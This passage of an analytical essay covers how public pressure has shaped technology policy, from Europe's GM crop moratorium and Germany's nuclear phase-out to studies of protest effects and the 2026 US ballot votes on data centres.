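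The campaigners had allies in office too, since Green parties had joined the governments of France, Germany and Italy. In June 1999 the governments of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new GM crops until the European Union had stricter rules. A crop needed 62 of the 87 votes in the Council of Ministers, so these five countries, with 30 votes between them, could deny it the Council's approval. The European Commission could legally have approved crops without the Council's support, as it had done with a GM maize in 1997, but it stopped trying. The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004.

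Here veto points helped the people who wanted restrictions, because a GM crop needed permission in advance.

### The GM Nation debate

Britain asked its public about GM crops in the summer of 2003, in a six-week exercise called GM Nation. Around 20,000 people attended more than 600 open meetings, and the organisers received 36,553 completed questionnaires. More than half of the respondents said GM crops should never be grown in Britain. The organisers also recruited a group of 77 people who roughly reflected the population. The group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members kept diaries of what they learned in between.

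Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues evaluated the debate without payment because its budget did not cover an evaluation. In *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005), they found that participants were not very representative and were more hostile to GM food than the wider public. In *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (2005), Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues compared the debate's questionnaires with a representative survey of 1,363 people taken just afterward. They found a public divided between outright opposition and considerable ambivalence.

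Ipsos' *GM Food* sets that survey, in the last column, beside four earlier ones:

| View of GM food in Britain | Dec 1996 | June 1998 | Feb 2003 | June 2003 | July–Sept 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 31% | 22% | 14% | 14% | 13% |
| Neither | 16% | 15% | 25% | 33% | 39% |
| Oppose | 50% | 58% | 56% | 46% | 36% |

The 1990s surveys used slightly different wording, and the last one asked many other questions about risk, so the trend is only approximate. Still, opponents seem to have become less certain without becoming supporters. People had much clearer views on who should regulate GM food. Only 19% were confident that the government did so adequately, and 79% wanted organisations separate from government to do it.

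The organisers partly answered the charge of bias by pointing to the 77 recruits, who also became more hostile as they learned more. They used this group as a control to argue that the general public's values were not completely different from those of an activist minority. Campbell and Townsend questioned that argument. According to an Open University course text, the organisers then played it down and stressed that the group showed how people's views evolved. A larger group chosen by lottery would have been more convincing on both points.

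The evaluators suggested that the debate had overstated anti-GM feeling, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). The government seems to have given the debate little weight in any case, since Rowe and colleagues found no clear sign that it influenced later policy.

Ministers relied more on large field trials, which had compared the wildlife in GM and conventional fields. The GM beet and oilseed rape fields had fewer weeds and insects, mainly because the weedkillers farmers could spray on these crops worked so well. The GM maize fields had more weeds and insects than the conventional ones. In March 2004 the government rejected the GM beet and oilseed rape and accepted the maize with conditions, but its maker, Bayer, soon withdrew it. The trials produced some of the best evidence for the campaigners' case, although campaigners had attacked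 the fields.

### What Europe gave up

Research has not supported the fear that GM food would make people ill. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the evidence and found no good sign that GM food was riskier to eat than other food. Europe also missed some benefits. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops had raised yields by an average of 22% and cut pesticide use by 37%, with larger gains in developing countries. A 2022 model by Emma Kovak and colleagues estimated that growing GM crops widely in Europe could save greenhouse gases equal to 7.5% of its farm emissions, mostly because higher yields would reduce the need for farmland elsewhere.

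Other objections have held up better. Three companies sold about half of the world's GM seed in the late 1990s, and their patents could stop farmers from saving seed for the next year. Public anger was probably one reason Monsanto promised in 1999 not to sell seeds engineered to produce sterile plants. People also had good reason to fear that GM crops would be hard to recall. In 2000 a maize called StarLink, which American regulators had approved only for animals, turned up in taco shells and led to a large recall. After BSE, people could reasonably doubt a government's promise that nothing like this would happen.

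However, Europeans who disliked the dominance of a few large seed companies helped to protect those companies from smaller competitors by supporting strict rules. An industry survey in 2011 put the average cost of bringing a new GM trait to market at $136 million, about a quarter of it for regulatory work. Monsanto could pay this, but a university or a small breeder usually could not.

### Golden Rice

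The most serious accusation against opponents of GM crops is that they let children die. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced that they had engineered Golden Rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year, many of whom die. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay to Golden Rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million life years over a decade in India alone. They reasoned that a government would turn down such benefits only if it saw equally large costs in approving the rice. They put these perceived costs at $199 million a year or more and treated the figure as a measure of the opposition's power.

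The estimate assumes that Golden Rice had been available since the early 2000s. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that it was still not ready, and that breeders had struggled to make it yield as well as the varieties farmers already grew. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a version with up to 23 times as much appeared only in 2005. In 2017 Indian researchers reported that, in one line of Golden Rice, the new DNA had landed inside a gene the plant needed to grow properly.

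The estimate implies a loss of about 140,000 life years for each year of delay, so it matters a great deal how much of the delay these setbacks caused. If breeding would have taken eight of the ten years anyway, opponents would be responsible for 280,000 of the lost life years, a fifth of the total. Supporters of Golden Rice answer that strict regulation slowed the breeding too, because it limited outdoor trials and made it expensive to switch to a better version. Nobody has separated these causes convincingly. The loss also depends on how many children get vitamin A from other sources, such as capsules.

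The scientists sometimes gave people reasons to distrust them. A 2012 study reported that one bowl of Golden Rice could supply more than half of a Chinese child's recommended daily vitamin A. The journal retracted it in 2015, partly because the researchers had no good evidence that all the parents had given proper consent.

In 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for growing. Farmers had begun to harvest it, but a court stopped them in 2024 after campaigners and farmers' groups sued. Opponents are more clearly responsible for this delay than for earlier ones, because breeding problems cannot explain it.

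### Gene-edited crops in 2026

The EU has relaxed its rules for some gene-edited crops. Gene editing can change a plant's DNA without adding any from another species, but the EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the GM laws of 2001 covered it. According to the European Commission, a new regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, so the old rules cover gene-edited crops until then.

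The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) explains that the law divides plants made with these techniques into two categories. Regulators will treat a plant as conventional if it has only a few changes that ordinary breeding could also have produced. Plants with more complex changes stay under the GM rules. At Parliament's request, so do plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides, the two traits behind most of the GM crops that Europeans rejected.

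Opponents also won some protection for farmers who want to avoid the technology. Organic farms may not use plants from either category, and a European Parliament summary describes a voluntary code of conduct meant to make patent licences fairer. *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, by the campaign group GMWatch, reports that Slovakia and a group of German organic breeders filed separate challenges to the law.

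The new rules will apply 29 years after five governments blocked new approvals. Pausing for a few years to settle the safety questions was reasonable given what people knew in 1999. The time Europe then took to distinguish between plants with very different risks is much harder to justify.

### How Germany gave up nuclear power

In February 1975 winegrowers, farmers and students occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, in south-western Germany, and the station was never built. Protests spread to other sites, and the movement helped to found the Green party in 1980. In 1986 fallout from Chernobyl reached much of the country. The last new German reactor opened in 1989.

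The Greens entered national government in 1998 with the Social Democrats. Together they banned new reactors and negotiated a plan with the power companies to close the existing ones by about 2022. In 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition let the reactors run longer, so the last would have closed in the 2030s.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima power station in Japan. About 250,000 Germans demonstrated in the following weeks. Merkel suspended the extension of reactor lifetimes almost at once and took eight older reactors offline. Later that month her party lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed since 1953, to a coalition led by the Greens. In June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three shut on 15 April 2023, slightly late because Russia had cut off gas supplies.

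France and Britain kept their reactors after Fukushima, so the disaster alone does not explain Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power. The German anti-nuclear movement had spent 36 years building a party and winning voters, and an earlier government had already written the phase-out plan that Merkel returned to.

### What the closures cost

The cost of the closures is hard to estimate because so much else changed. Coal may still have replaced the reactors, even though German coal plants generated roughly as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010. Germany more than doubled its renewable capacity in that time, from 52 to 112 gigawatts, and without the closures the new wind and solar power could have replaced coal instead.

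Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, used machine learning to estimate how the phase-out changed electricity generation. They trained an algorithm on hourly data about German power plants, electricity demand, fuel prices and renewable output, then used it to predict each plant's hourly generation with the closures and with the reactors still running. The difference between the two predictions is their estimate of the phase-out's effect. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, explains that the data cover 2010 to 2019, and that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

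Jarvis and colleagues put the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or about €36 to €96 per resident. Most of this cost comes from early deaths caused by air pollution from coal plants. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes an estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year from an earlier working paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020). That draft put the total cost at $12 billion a year, well above the published range, so its estimate of deaths may also be too high.

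### Whether avoided accidents could justify the cost

The range of €3 billion to €8 billion leaves out any accidents the phase-out prevented, an omission that supporters of the policy object to. Jarvis and colleagues considered accidents separately and concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate their risk or cost to think the closures worthwhile. The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, summarises the draft's figures as about $200 million a year for accidents and waste together, and $2 billion on an extreme assumption.

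A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Take an accident that costs €200 billion, close to the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. To be worth €3 billion a year, closing ten reactors would have to remove a yearly accident risk of

3 / 200 = 1.5%

or one accident in about 670 years of running a single reactor. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 years in total and had two disasters on this scale, which is one in about 7,000. German reactors would therefore have to be ten times as dangerous as the world average, although none stood on a coast exposed to large tsunamis.

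If an accident in a crowded country could cost €2 trillion, closing the reactors would break even at one accident in about 6,700 reactor-years, which is close to the historical rate. A 1992 study for the German economics ministry put the worst case in the trillions. But the worst case is much less likely than an ordinary meltdown, and using the higher estimates of deaths from coal would push the break-even accident rate back up. The phase-out probably did more harm than good, though two disasters are too few to reliably estimate how likely a third was.

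Opponents of nuclear power could also have demanded that coal close first. Germany did not set a legal end date for coal until 2020, and it chose 2038. Most of the harm came from closing nuclear plants before coal plants, and a movement worried about public health had good reason to reverse that order.

A 2015 survey found that 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests that a nuclear accident is easy to picture, while nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. By April 2023, with energy prices high, 59% of Germans told the broadcaster ARD that closing the last reactors was wrong. The government closed them anyway. The operators had planned for years to dismantle the plants and had not ordered new fuel, so reversing the decision had become much more expensive than in 2011.

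### Why valuable technologies go unused

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* compares nuclear power with geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calls all three "technological temptations" because people held back from them despite large potential benefits. Challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines more than a month earlier, but the first COVID-19 challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

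AI Impacts gives much of the credit or blame to social norms backed by enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would risk a fine and its whole standing in medicine. Scientists have the most influence while a technology is new. Climate researchers treated geoengineering as almost taboo until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo, and the number of papers on the subject then rose more than twentyfold in two years. Disasters can shape opinion for much longer. Opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left black men with syphilis untreated for decades until 1972.

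Opposition can also make its own predictions come true. Many technologies get cheaper by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. At 20% per doubling, the cost falls by almost half after three doublings:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

If protests and regulation stop production after the first doubling, the cost stays at 80% of the original, and opponents can truthfully say that the technology is expensive. AI Impacts thinks this happened to nuclear power from about 1970. This cannot fully explain nuclear power's rising costs, because they also rose in France, which built dozens of reactors with firm government support.

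AI Impacts is most doubtful that anyone had a strong incentive to pursue nuclear power. Cleaner air from nuclear power would have benefited millions of people, but no company could have charged them for it. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create, so the norms that restrained nuclear power may be too weak to restrain them. And if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, AI would need to be safer than reactors were.

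### Telling useful restraint from costly restraint

The most useful question before restricting a technology is what people will use instead. When Americans gave up CFC sprays, manufacturers switched to cheaper gases that did not harm ozone. When Europeans refused GM soya, they ate ordinary soya at a slightly higher price. When Germany closed its reactors, it burned more coal than it would have otherwise. German officials could have predicted this in 2011, because the coal plants already existed and the deaths from their pollution were well documented.

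A delay is also easier to defend if people use it to learn something. Britain's field trials found harm to wildlife that varied from crop to crop. Activists who destroyed trials elsewhere made it harder to find out whether their concerns were justified. GM field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

Voters tend to overlook harm to people in other countries. During a food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused American maize that might be GM, partly because its leaders feared for exports to Europe. European shoppers had little to lose by being cautious about soya, but their caution also affected hungry people who had no vote in Europe.

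Nobody can know in advance how likely a rare disaster is, or whether a new food will prove harmless after thirty years. But a government can find out what will replace the technology, plan the research a delay is meant to allow, and set a date to review the restriction. If Europe had done this in 1999, it might still have paused GM crops, but it would have had to justify the pause again a few years later.

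The same questions apply to a pause in developing frontier AI. If rivals with lower safety standards would take over the work, the pause would resemble replacing reactors with coal. If every leading developer stopped and researchers used the time to make the systems safer, it would be more like the American delay in approving thalidomide, which did patients little harm because they could take other sedatives.

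## How far policy follows the public: the measurements

Case histories show that governments sometimes do what campaigners ask, but they can't show how often this happens or what the governments would have done without a campaign. Researchers have tried to answer these questions by comparing opinion polls with laws, using the weather to isolate the effect of protests, and running experiments with politicians.

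### Why influence is hard to measure

One event can change public opinion and policy at the same time. Angela Merkel said that the Fukushima accident had changed her view of nuclear risk. If so, she might have closed some reactors even if nobody had marched, and the accident could explain why the protests and the closures happened at around the same time.

Officials also shape opinion, as American politicians did on climate change. A government that persuades voters to accept a technology and then adopts it will seem to have followed public opinion. The public can have influence without doing anything visible, as when the funders of the SPICE experiment postponed it because they expected objections.

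The historical record of protest has gaps too. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Charlie Harrison's study of past protests, pointed out that when a campaign stops a technology early, people later assume the technology was doomed anyway. Campaigns that collapse within weeks also leave little record, while people remember those that keep failing for years. Nobody knows whether these gaps make protest look more or less effective than it is.

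### Whose opinions American policy follows

The best-known measurement is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile. They also recorded the positions of major interest groups and whether the government made the change within four years.

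Considered alone, middle-income Americans' support for a policy predicted fairly well whether it was adopted. Gilens and Page then put the preferences of middle-income Americans, the rich and interest groups into one statistical model. The coefficient for middle-income Americans, which measures how strongly their support was linked to adoption, fell from 0.64 to 0.03. The coefficient was 0.76 for the rich and 0.56 for interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence, and journalists reported that America was an oligarchy.

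The model had to separate the influence of two groups who wanted nearly the same things. Bashir (2015) tested whether it could by generating artificial data in which middle-income citizens had about half as much influence as the rich. In more than a fifth of his trials, the method estimated that they had essentially none. Gilens and Page's result is therefore weak support for their conclusion that middle-income citizens have almost no influence. Bashir estimated that the result was only about two and a half times as likely if that conclusion was true as if these citizens had half as much influence as the rich.

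Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, took a simpler approach and counted. Majorities of the middle and the rich agreed on 89.6% of the proposals. They disagreed on 185:

| | Proposals | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| The middle in favour, the rich against | 78 | 20 (26%) |
| The rich in favour, the middle against | 107 | 40 (37%) |

A group wins if the government adopts a proposal the group favours or rejects one it opposes. The rich won 98 times and the middle class 87, which Branham and colleagues regard as a small difference. One win for the rich concerned a new technology, the abortion pill RU-486, which most of the middle class opposed.

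The count of wins overstates the middle's influence, because the middle more often wanted things to stay as they were. If the government had ignored both groups and adopted a third of all proposals, about the average in the data, it would have adopted 26 of the 78 that only the middle favored and rejected about 71 of the 107 that only the rich favored. The middle would then have won 97 times, more than it actually did. The adoption rates are a better guide. The government adopted 37% of the proposals that only the rich favored and 26% of those that only the middle favored, which suggests that the rich had a real but moderate advantage.

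In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens (2015) replied to a similar critique by arguing that ordinary citizens often get what they want, but perhaps only because richer people want it too. Citizens who benefit from this coincidence have no power to get what they want when the two groups disagree.

### Why the data cannot settle it

In earlier work, Gilens tried to separate income groups by keeping only proposals on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Support among the poor then seemed to make no difference to policy. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this result came from Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that exists within each of two sets of data disappears when they are combined.

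For example, suppose support among the rich and the poor always differs by exactly 20 points, and there are equally many proposals of each kind.

| | 30% of the poor in favour | 50% of the poor in favour | 70% of the poor in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals the rich like more | 40% adopted | 50% adopted | No cases |
| Proposals the poor like more | No cases | 30% adopted | 40% adopted |
| All proposals | 40% adopted | 40% adopted | 40% adopted |

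More support among the poor goes with a better chance of adoption within each kind of proposal, but seems to make no difference when the two kinds are pooled. When Enns accounted for the two kinds in the real data, support among the poor mattered about as much as support among the rich.

But the same table fits the opposite conclusion. A government that ignored the poor would produce exactly these figures if it adopted 30% of proposals backed by 30% of the rich, 40% of those backed by half of them, and 50% of those backed by 70%. Enns found the same problem in simulations where only the rich had influence. His corrected method still showed some influence for the poor. He concludes that these data can't show which income group policy follows. He does find that policy was linked to overall public opinion about as strongly as to the positions of interest groups.

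In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”*, Gelman (2026) discusses the result with Enns and asks whether it changes much, since rich people still seem to rule. Enns agrees that the super-rich probably have far more influence, but the data don't cover them. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two Californian public school teachers might earn together, so its position is very different from that of the owners of AI companies.

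A commenter on Gelman's post raised another limit, that pollsters mostly ask about proposals some powerful group already supports. If the public mainly struggles to get ideas onto the agenda, these studies would miss that difficulty. Bashir also found at least nine questions about one trade agreement, NAFTA, each counted as a separate victory for the rich.

Voters' party may matter more than their income. *The Party or the Purse?* (Lax, Phillips and Zelizer, 2019) examined 49 Senate votes from 2001 to 2015 and found that other researchers had overstated the influence of the affluent. When the rich disagreed with voters in a senator's own party, the senator tended to side with those voters. This gives AI campaigners more reason to win support among voters of both parties.

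Large majorities often fail to get the policy changes they want, whoever has the influence. When at least 80% of middle-income Americans favoured a change, the government made it within four years only 47% of the time, compared with 52% for the rich. On that record, the fact that 66% of Americans want more regulation of AI does not mean that a law will follow.

### Rain on the Tea Party

Studies of opinion don't measure what happens when people act on it. Protests are largest where people are already angry, so comparing places with large and small protests mostly measures the anger. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rain to avoid this problem. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, held rallies across the United States against taxes and government spending. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended. Rain kept many others at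 home, and whether it rained in a given place that day was unrelated to its politics.

Madestam and colleagues compared counties that usually have the same chance of rain in April. Rain cut attendance by about half, or 0.082% of the county's population. In the 2010 elections for Congress, the Republican share of the vote was higher where the day had been dry. Their main estimate implies a difference of roughly 1.6 percentage points. Dividing the effect on votes by the effect on attendance gives the effect of the protest itself:

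1.6 / 0.082 ≈ 19

An extra 0.1% of the population at a rally raised the Republican vote share by about 1.9 percentage points. Each extra protester brought in more than one extra Republican vote. Members of Congress whose districts had large rallies also voted more conservatively afterwards, and Democratic members were more likely to retire.

Politicians could not have learned much about local opinion from a crowd that was large only because of good weather. Madestam and colleagues think the rallies worked mainly by bringing together people who then kept organising. Counties with dry weather on the day had about 13% more local Tea Party organisers the following year than rainy counties, and their next rallies were about twice as large. This fits the PauseAI organisers' belief that personal ties keep people in a movement.

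The method assumes that rain affected the election only by keeping people away from the rallies. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies and found 194 other variables that researchers had linked to the weather, any of which might also influence the result. This objection is serious in general but weaker here, because the other effects of one rainy Wednesday had a year and a half to fade before the election. Madestam and colleagues also repeated the analysis with rain on other dates from 1980 to 2008, and no date produced as large a combined effect. However, rain may also have made the rallies shorter and gloomier for those who came. In that case, good weather still helped the movement, but the 1.9-point estimate overstates the effect of crowd size.

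Unlike most movements, the Tea Party also benefited from sympathetic television coverage and from supporting a party that was already likely to gain seats.

### Violence, numbers and unity

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studied black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Nonviolent protests also drew news coverage of civil rights, especially when police or white mobs attacked the marchers. When protesters started the violence, coverage and political speeches turned towards crime and disorder.

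Wasow used rain to estimate the effect of the riots that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968. He found that the violence shifted 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points of the white vote to the Republicans, probably enough to win Richard Nixon that year's close election. The range is wide, and Mellon's objection also applies, but the result still supports PauseAI's refusal to work with violent groups. Radical tactics helped moderates in the online experiments, but those experiments measured support for an organisation, which a movement can gain while losing an election.

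In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested how protest affects politicians by showing members of Belgium's national and regional parliaments television news reports about a demonstration. The reports varied in Tilly's four qualities of a movement: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Larger and more united crowds had the most effect. Politicians who saw reports of such crowds considered the issue more important, moved closer to the protesters' position and were more willing to act.

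Wouters and Walgrave randomly assigned politicians to news reports, so shared causes and prior opinions cannot explain the differences in how the politicians responded. But they measured what the politicians intended to do just after watching the news, before any lobbyist or party leader had spoken to them. The AI campaigns have so far been weak on the two qualities that mattered most, because their marches are small and the marchers often have different complaints.

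In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Chenoweth later noticed that none had failed when at least 3.5% of the population took part at the campaign's peak, a figure campaigners often quote. In Britain, 3.5% would be about 2.4 million people, and in the United States about 12 million.

This "3.5% rule" covers attempts to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence, not campaigns for a new law in a democracy, where a government can ignore a huge march and survive until the next election. Chenoweth has since pointed to exceptions, including Bahrain's 2011 uprising, which passed the threshold but failed. The 3.5% figure isn't a minimum either. The 1982 nuclear freeze rally in New York drew less than half a percent of Americans, and a letter was enough to stop the SCoPEx flight.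 When 3.5% of a country does protest, many more people probably sympathise, so the turnout may be a sign that the government has already lost its support.

### Harrison's estimates for technology

None of these studies concerns a campaign to restrain a technology. Harrison tried to fill this gap by estimating how far protest had raised the chance of several outcomes.

| Outcome | Harrison's estimate, in percentage points |
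|---|---|
| British climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to new GM crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's shift towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| The nuclear treaties that followed | 5–15 |
| Cancellation of SPICE | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFC sprays | 5–25 |
| Stricter international limits on CFCs | 1–10 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
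| Sweden giving up its nuclear programme | 1–15 |

These figures are Harrison's judgements, and he says he spent only two to four hours on each case. He invites corrections, and some details are wrong. He dates the Saami Council's letter about SCoPEx to 2022 instead of 2021, and says that Harvard's committee stopped the flight, although it was the Swedish Space Corporation that did so.

The ranking of the estimates is more credible than their size. Harrison gives protest more influence over what one government or university did than over treaties, which fits the history of the test ban and the INF Treaty. His highest estimate is for Britain's climate policies after the protests by Extinction Rebellion. He thinks that without the protests, the country would have made its promise to reach net zero emissions one to three years later. A single probability describes this kind of influence badly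 because the effect depends on the year. If protest moved a promise from 2021 to 2019, the promise existed in 2020 because of the protest but would have existed by 2022 anyway.

### The mistake of treating success as certain

Harrison first calculated influence by subtracting the probability of the outcome without protest from 100%. A commenter objected that an outcome's having happened doesn't mean that protest had made it certain. Harrison agreed and changed his definition to

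influence = P(outcome with protest) − P(outcome without protest)

Suppose a government is 60% likely to ban a chemical if nobody protests and 70% likely if people do. Protest raises the chance of a ban by 10 percentage points, but if the ban passes, the first method puts the effect of protest at 40 points.

A campaigner might also want to know how likely it is that a particular victory depended on protest. Of 100 governments in this position, all facing protests, 70 would pass the ban. Assuming that protests never dissuade a government from passing it, 60 of those 70 would have done so anyway. Protest would therefore have made the difference in 10 of the 70 victories, or one in seven.

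The correction does not solve the problem of how the cases were selected. Harrison looked for technologies that somebody had restrained and protesters had opposed. Suppose governments restrict 20 of every 100 technologies that people protest against, and also 20 of every 100 that nobody protests against. Protest would then make no difference, but someone who studied only the 20 restricted technologies that drew protests would find protest before every restriction.

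Harrison mentions a list that could support a better test. Researchers have documented 61 automated systems, for tasks such as detecting fraud or recognising faces, that Western governments cancelled between 2011 and 2020. Protest was important in many of the cancellations. Adding similar systems that governments kept, and recording which of those faced protests, would show whether protest made cancellation more likely.

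### What the methods agree on

The strongest evidence, which comes from the rainfall evidence and the Belgian experiment, shows that protest can change votes and politicians' intentions. The evidence that it changes laws is weaker, because many other people have to agree before a law passes. The polling studies and the case histories both suggest that the public has some influence, but neither gives a reliable measure of how much. In both, the status quo often survives even when large majorities want change. Harrison's estimates are the most relevant to AI but the least reliable.

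### A study of influence on AI policy

The Tea Party study would be hard to repeat for AI. Madestam and colleagues studied rallies in 542 counties, while the walkout to freeze AI reached only 50 cities and drew small crowds. An experiment would be more practical. Campaign groups rarely have enough volunteers to contact every politician, so they could let researchers choose at random whom to contact first.

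American state legislators would be good subjects, since there are more than 7,000 of them and many states consider similar AI bills. Researchers could divide the legislators in each state into four groups, which would receive a briefing from an AI specialist, letters and visits from constituents, both, or neither. Briefings alone should have a clear effect if ControlAI is right that politicians mainly lack information, but should do little without pressure from constituents if PauseAI's organisers are right.

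Before starting, the researchers would publish what they planned to measure. Sponsoring a bill is a useful sign of support, but it is easy to do, so they should also record votes, especially votes against a legislator's own party leaders. Suppose 20% of legislators would sponsor a bill without any contact and 30% would do so after a campaign. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 290 legislators in each group, or 1,160 in all, so the US House of Representatives, with 435 members, is too small.

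A legislator who received letters might also persuade a colleague who did not, which would make the campaign look less effective than it was. To check for this, the researchers could contact no one in a few randomly chosen states and compare the legislators there with uncontacted legislators in the other states.

An experiment like this cannot measure influence on a treaty, because nobody can run the same negotiation a hundred times. Researchers could instead ask forecasters, before each large campaign about AI begins, how likely its goal is to be achieved with and without the campaign. The researchers would have to register every campaign at the start, including those that later collapse. Only one of the two forecasts could be tested, since the campaign either happens or doesn't, but the forecasters would have made both before they knew the outcome.

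## Whether public pressure is changing AI policy

The United States produced plenty of rough evidence about AI campaigns in 2026, though nobody has yet run a controlled experiment on them. Towns voted on whether to allow data centres, AI companies and their critics spent tens of millions of dollars on elections, and members of Congress wrote stricter bills. To judge the public's role in this, we have to separate what people think about AI from its salience, or how much the issue matters to them.

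### What people think

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll from October 2026. In May, seven in ten told Gallup they would oppose an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In November, 76% of voters said the same in an NBC exit poll, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Opposition may have grown between the two polls, or voters may differ from other adults.

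People can object to a data centre being built near them without objecting to AI. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". When he explained that data centres power services such as Netflix, some replied that those services already worked fine. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, also quotes the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, who takes complaints about water and electricity seriously but thinks wider worries about AI affect how people see data centres.

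Americans are unusually worried about AI. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether its growing use made them more concerned or more excited. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 34% in the median country and 16% in South Korea. Most of the local votes on data centres came later, so they cannot have started this worry.

### How much AI weighs with voters

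Polls taken around the midterm elections seem to contradict one another about how much AI mattered.

| Poll | Question | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue in deciding their vote | Under 0.5% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% |
| NBC exit poll, November | How important AI and data centres were to their choice for Congress | 56% (crucial or major) |

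Most of the difference comes from the questions asked. A voter can name only one most important issue but can call any number of issues major. Neither kind of question measures how many people would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue.

Even 1% of voters can matter in a close race. Suppose that 1% decide on AI alone, and four in five of them vote against the candidate who favours data centres. If they would otherwise have split evenly, they shift the margin by 0.6 percentage points towards the other candidate. That would decide very few races in a landslide like that of November 2026.

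The figures for voters' single most important issue probably understate AI's effect, though. A voter who blames a data centre for her higher electricity bill may tell a pollster that she voted on the cost of living. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) add in *Was this the AI election?* that guns and abortion have never been among most voters' top five issues, yet the people who vote on them alone can swing elections.

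Technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics of Democratic advertising, just behind foreign policy. Newsweek reports that Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found anti-technology or anti-data-centre advertisements in more than 130 races. Because strategists usually test their messages, this advertising is better evidence of salience than a politician's speech. However, it shows only what strategists expected to work, and they could all be mistaken in the same way.

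### Forty wins out of 41

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side against development won 40 (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Voters passed 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have allowed or endorsed them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for some large developments.

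The 27 measures that passed included five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on very large developments, including any that would need over 20 megawatts of power. But nine of the 40 results were advisory, and four concerned separate pieces of land in Wilmington, Ohio.

The places that voted were not a random sample either. A measure to restrict data centres usually reaches the ballot because residents have already organised. Opponents may also have put some of the 13 rejected measures on the ballot, since a referendum on a council's decision often starts with a petition against it. The national polls show widespread opposition, but they do not suggest that data centres would lose 98% of votes everywhere.

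A binding local vote is nevertheless the clearest example of public influence on AI, because the voters make the decision themselves. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 people where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents also voted to remove the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. The influence is less certain on a larger scale, because a company that cannot build in one town may build the same data centre in the next county.

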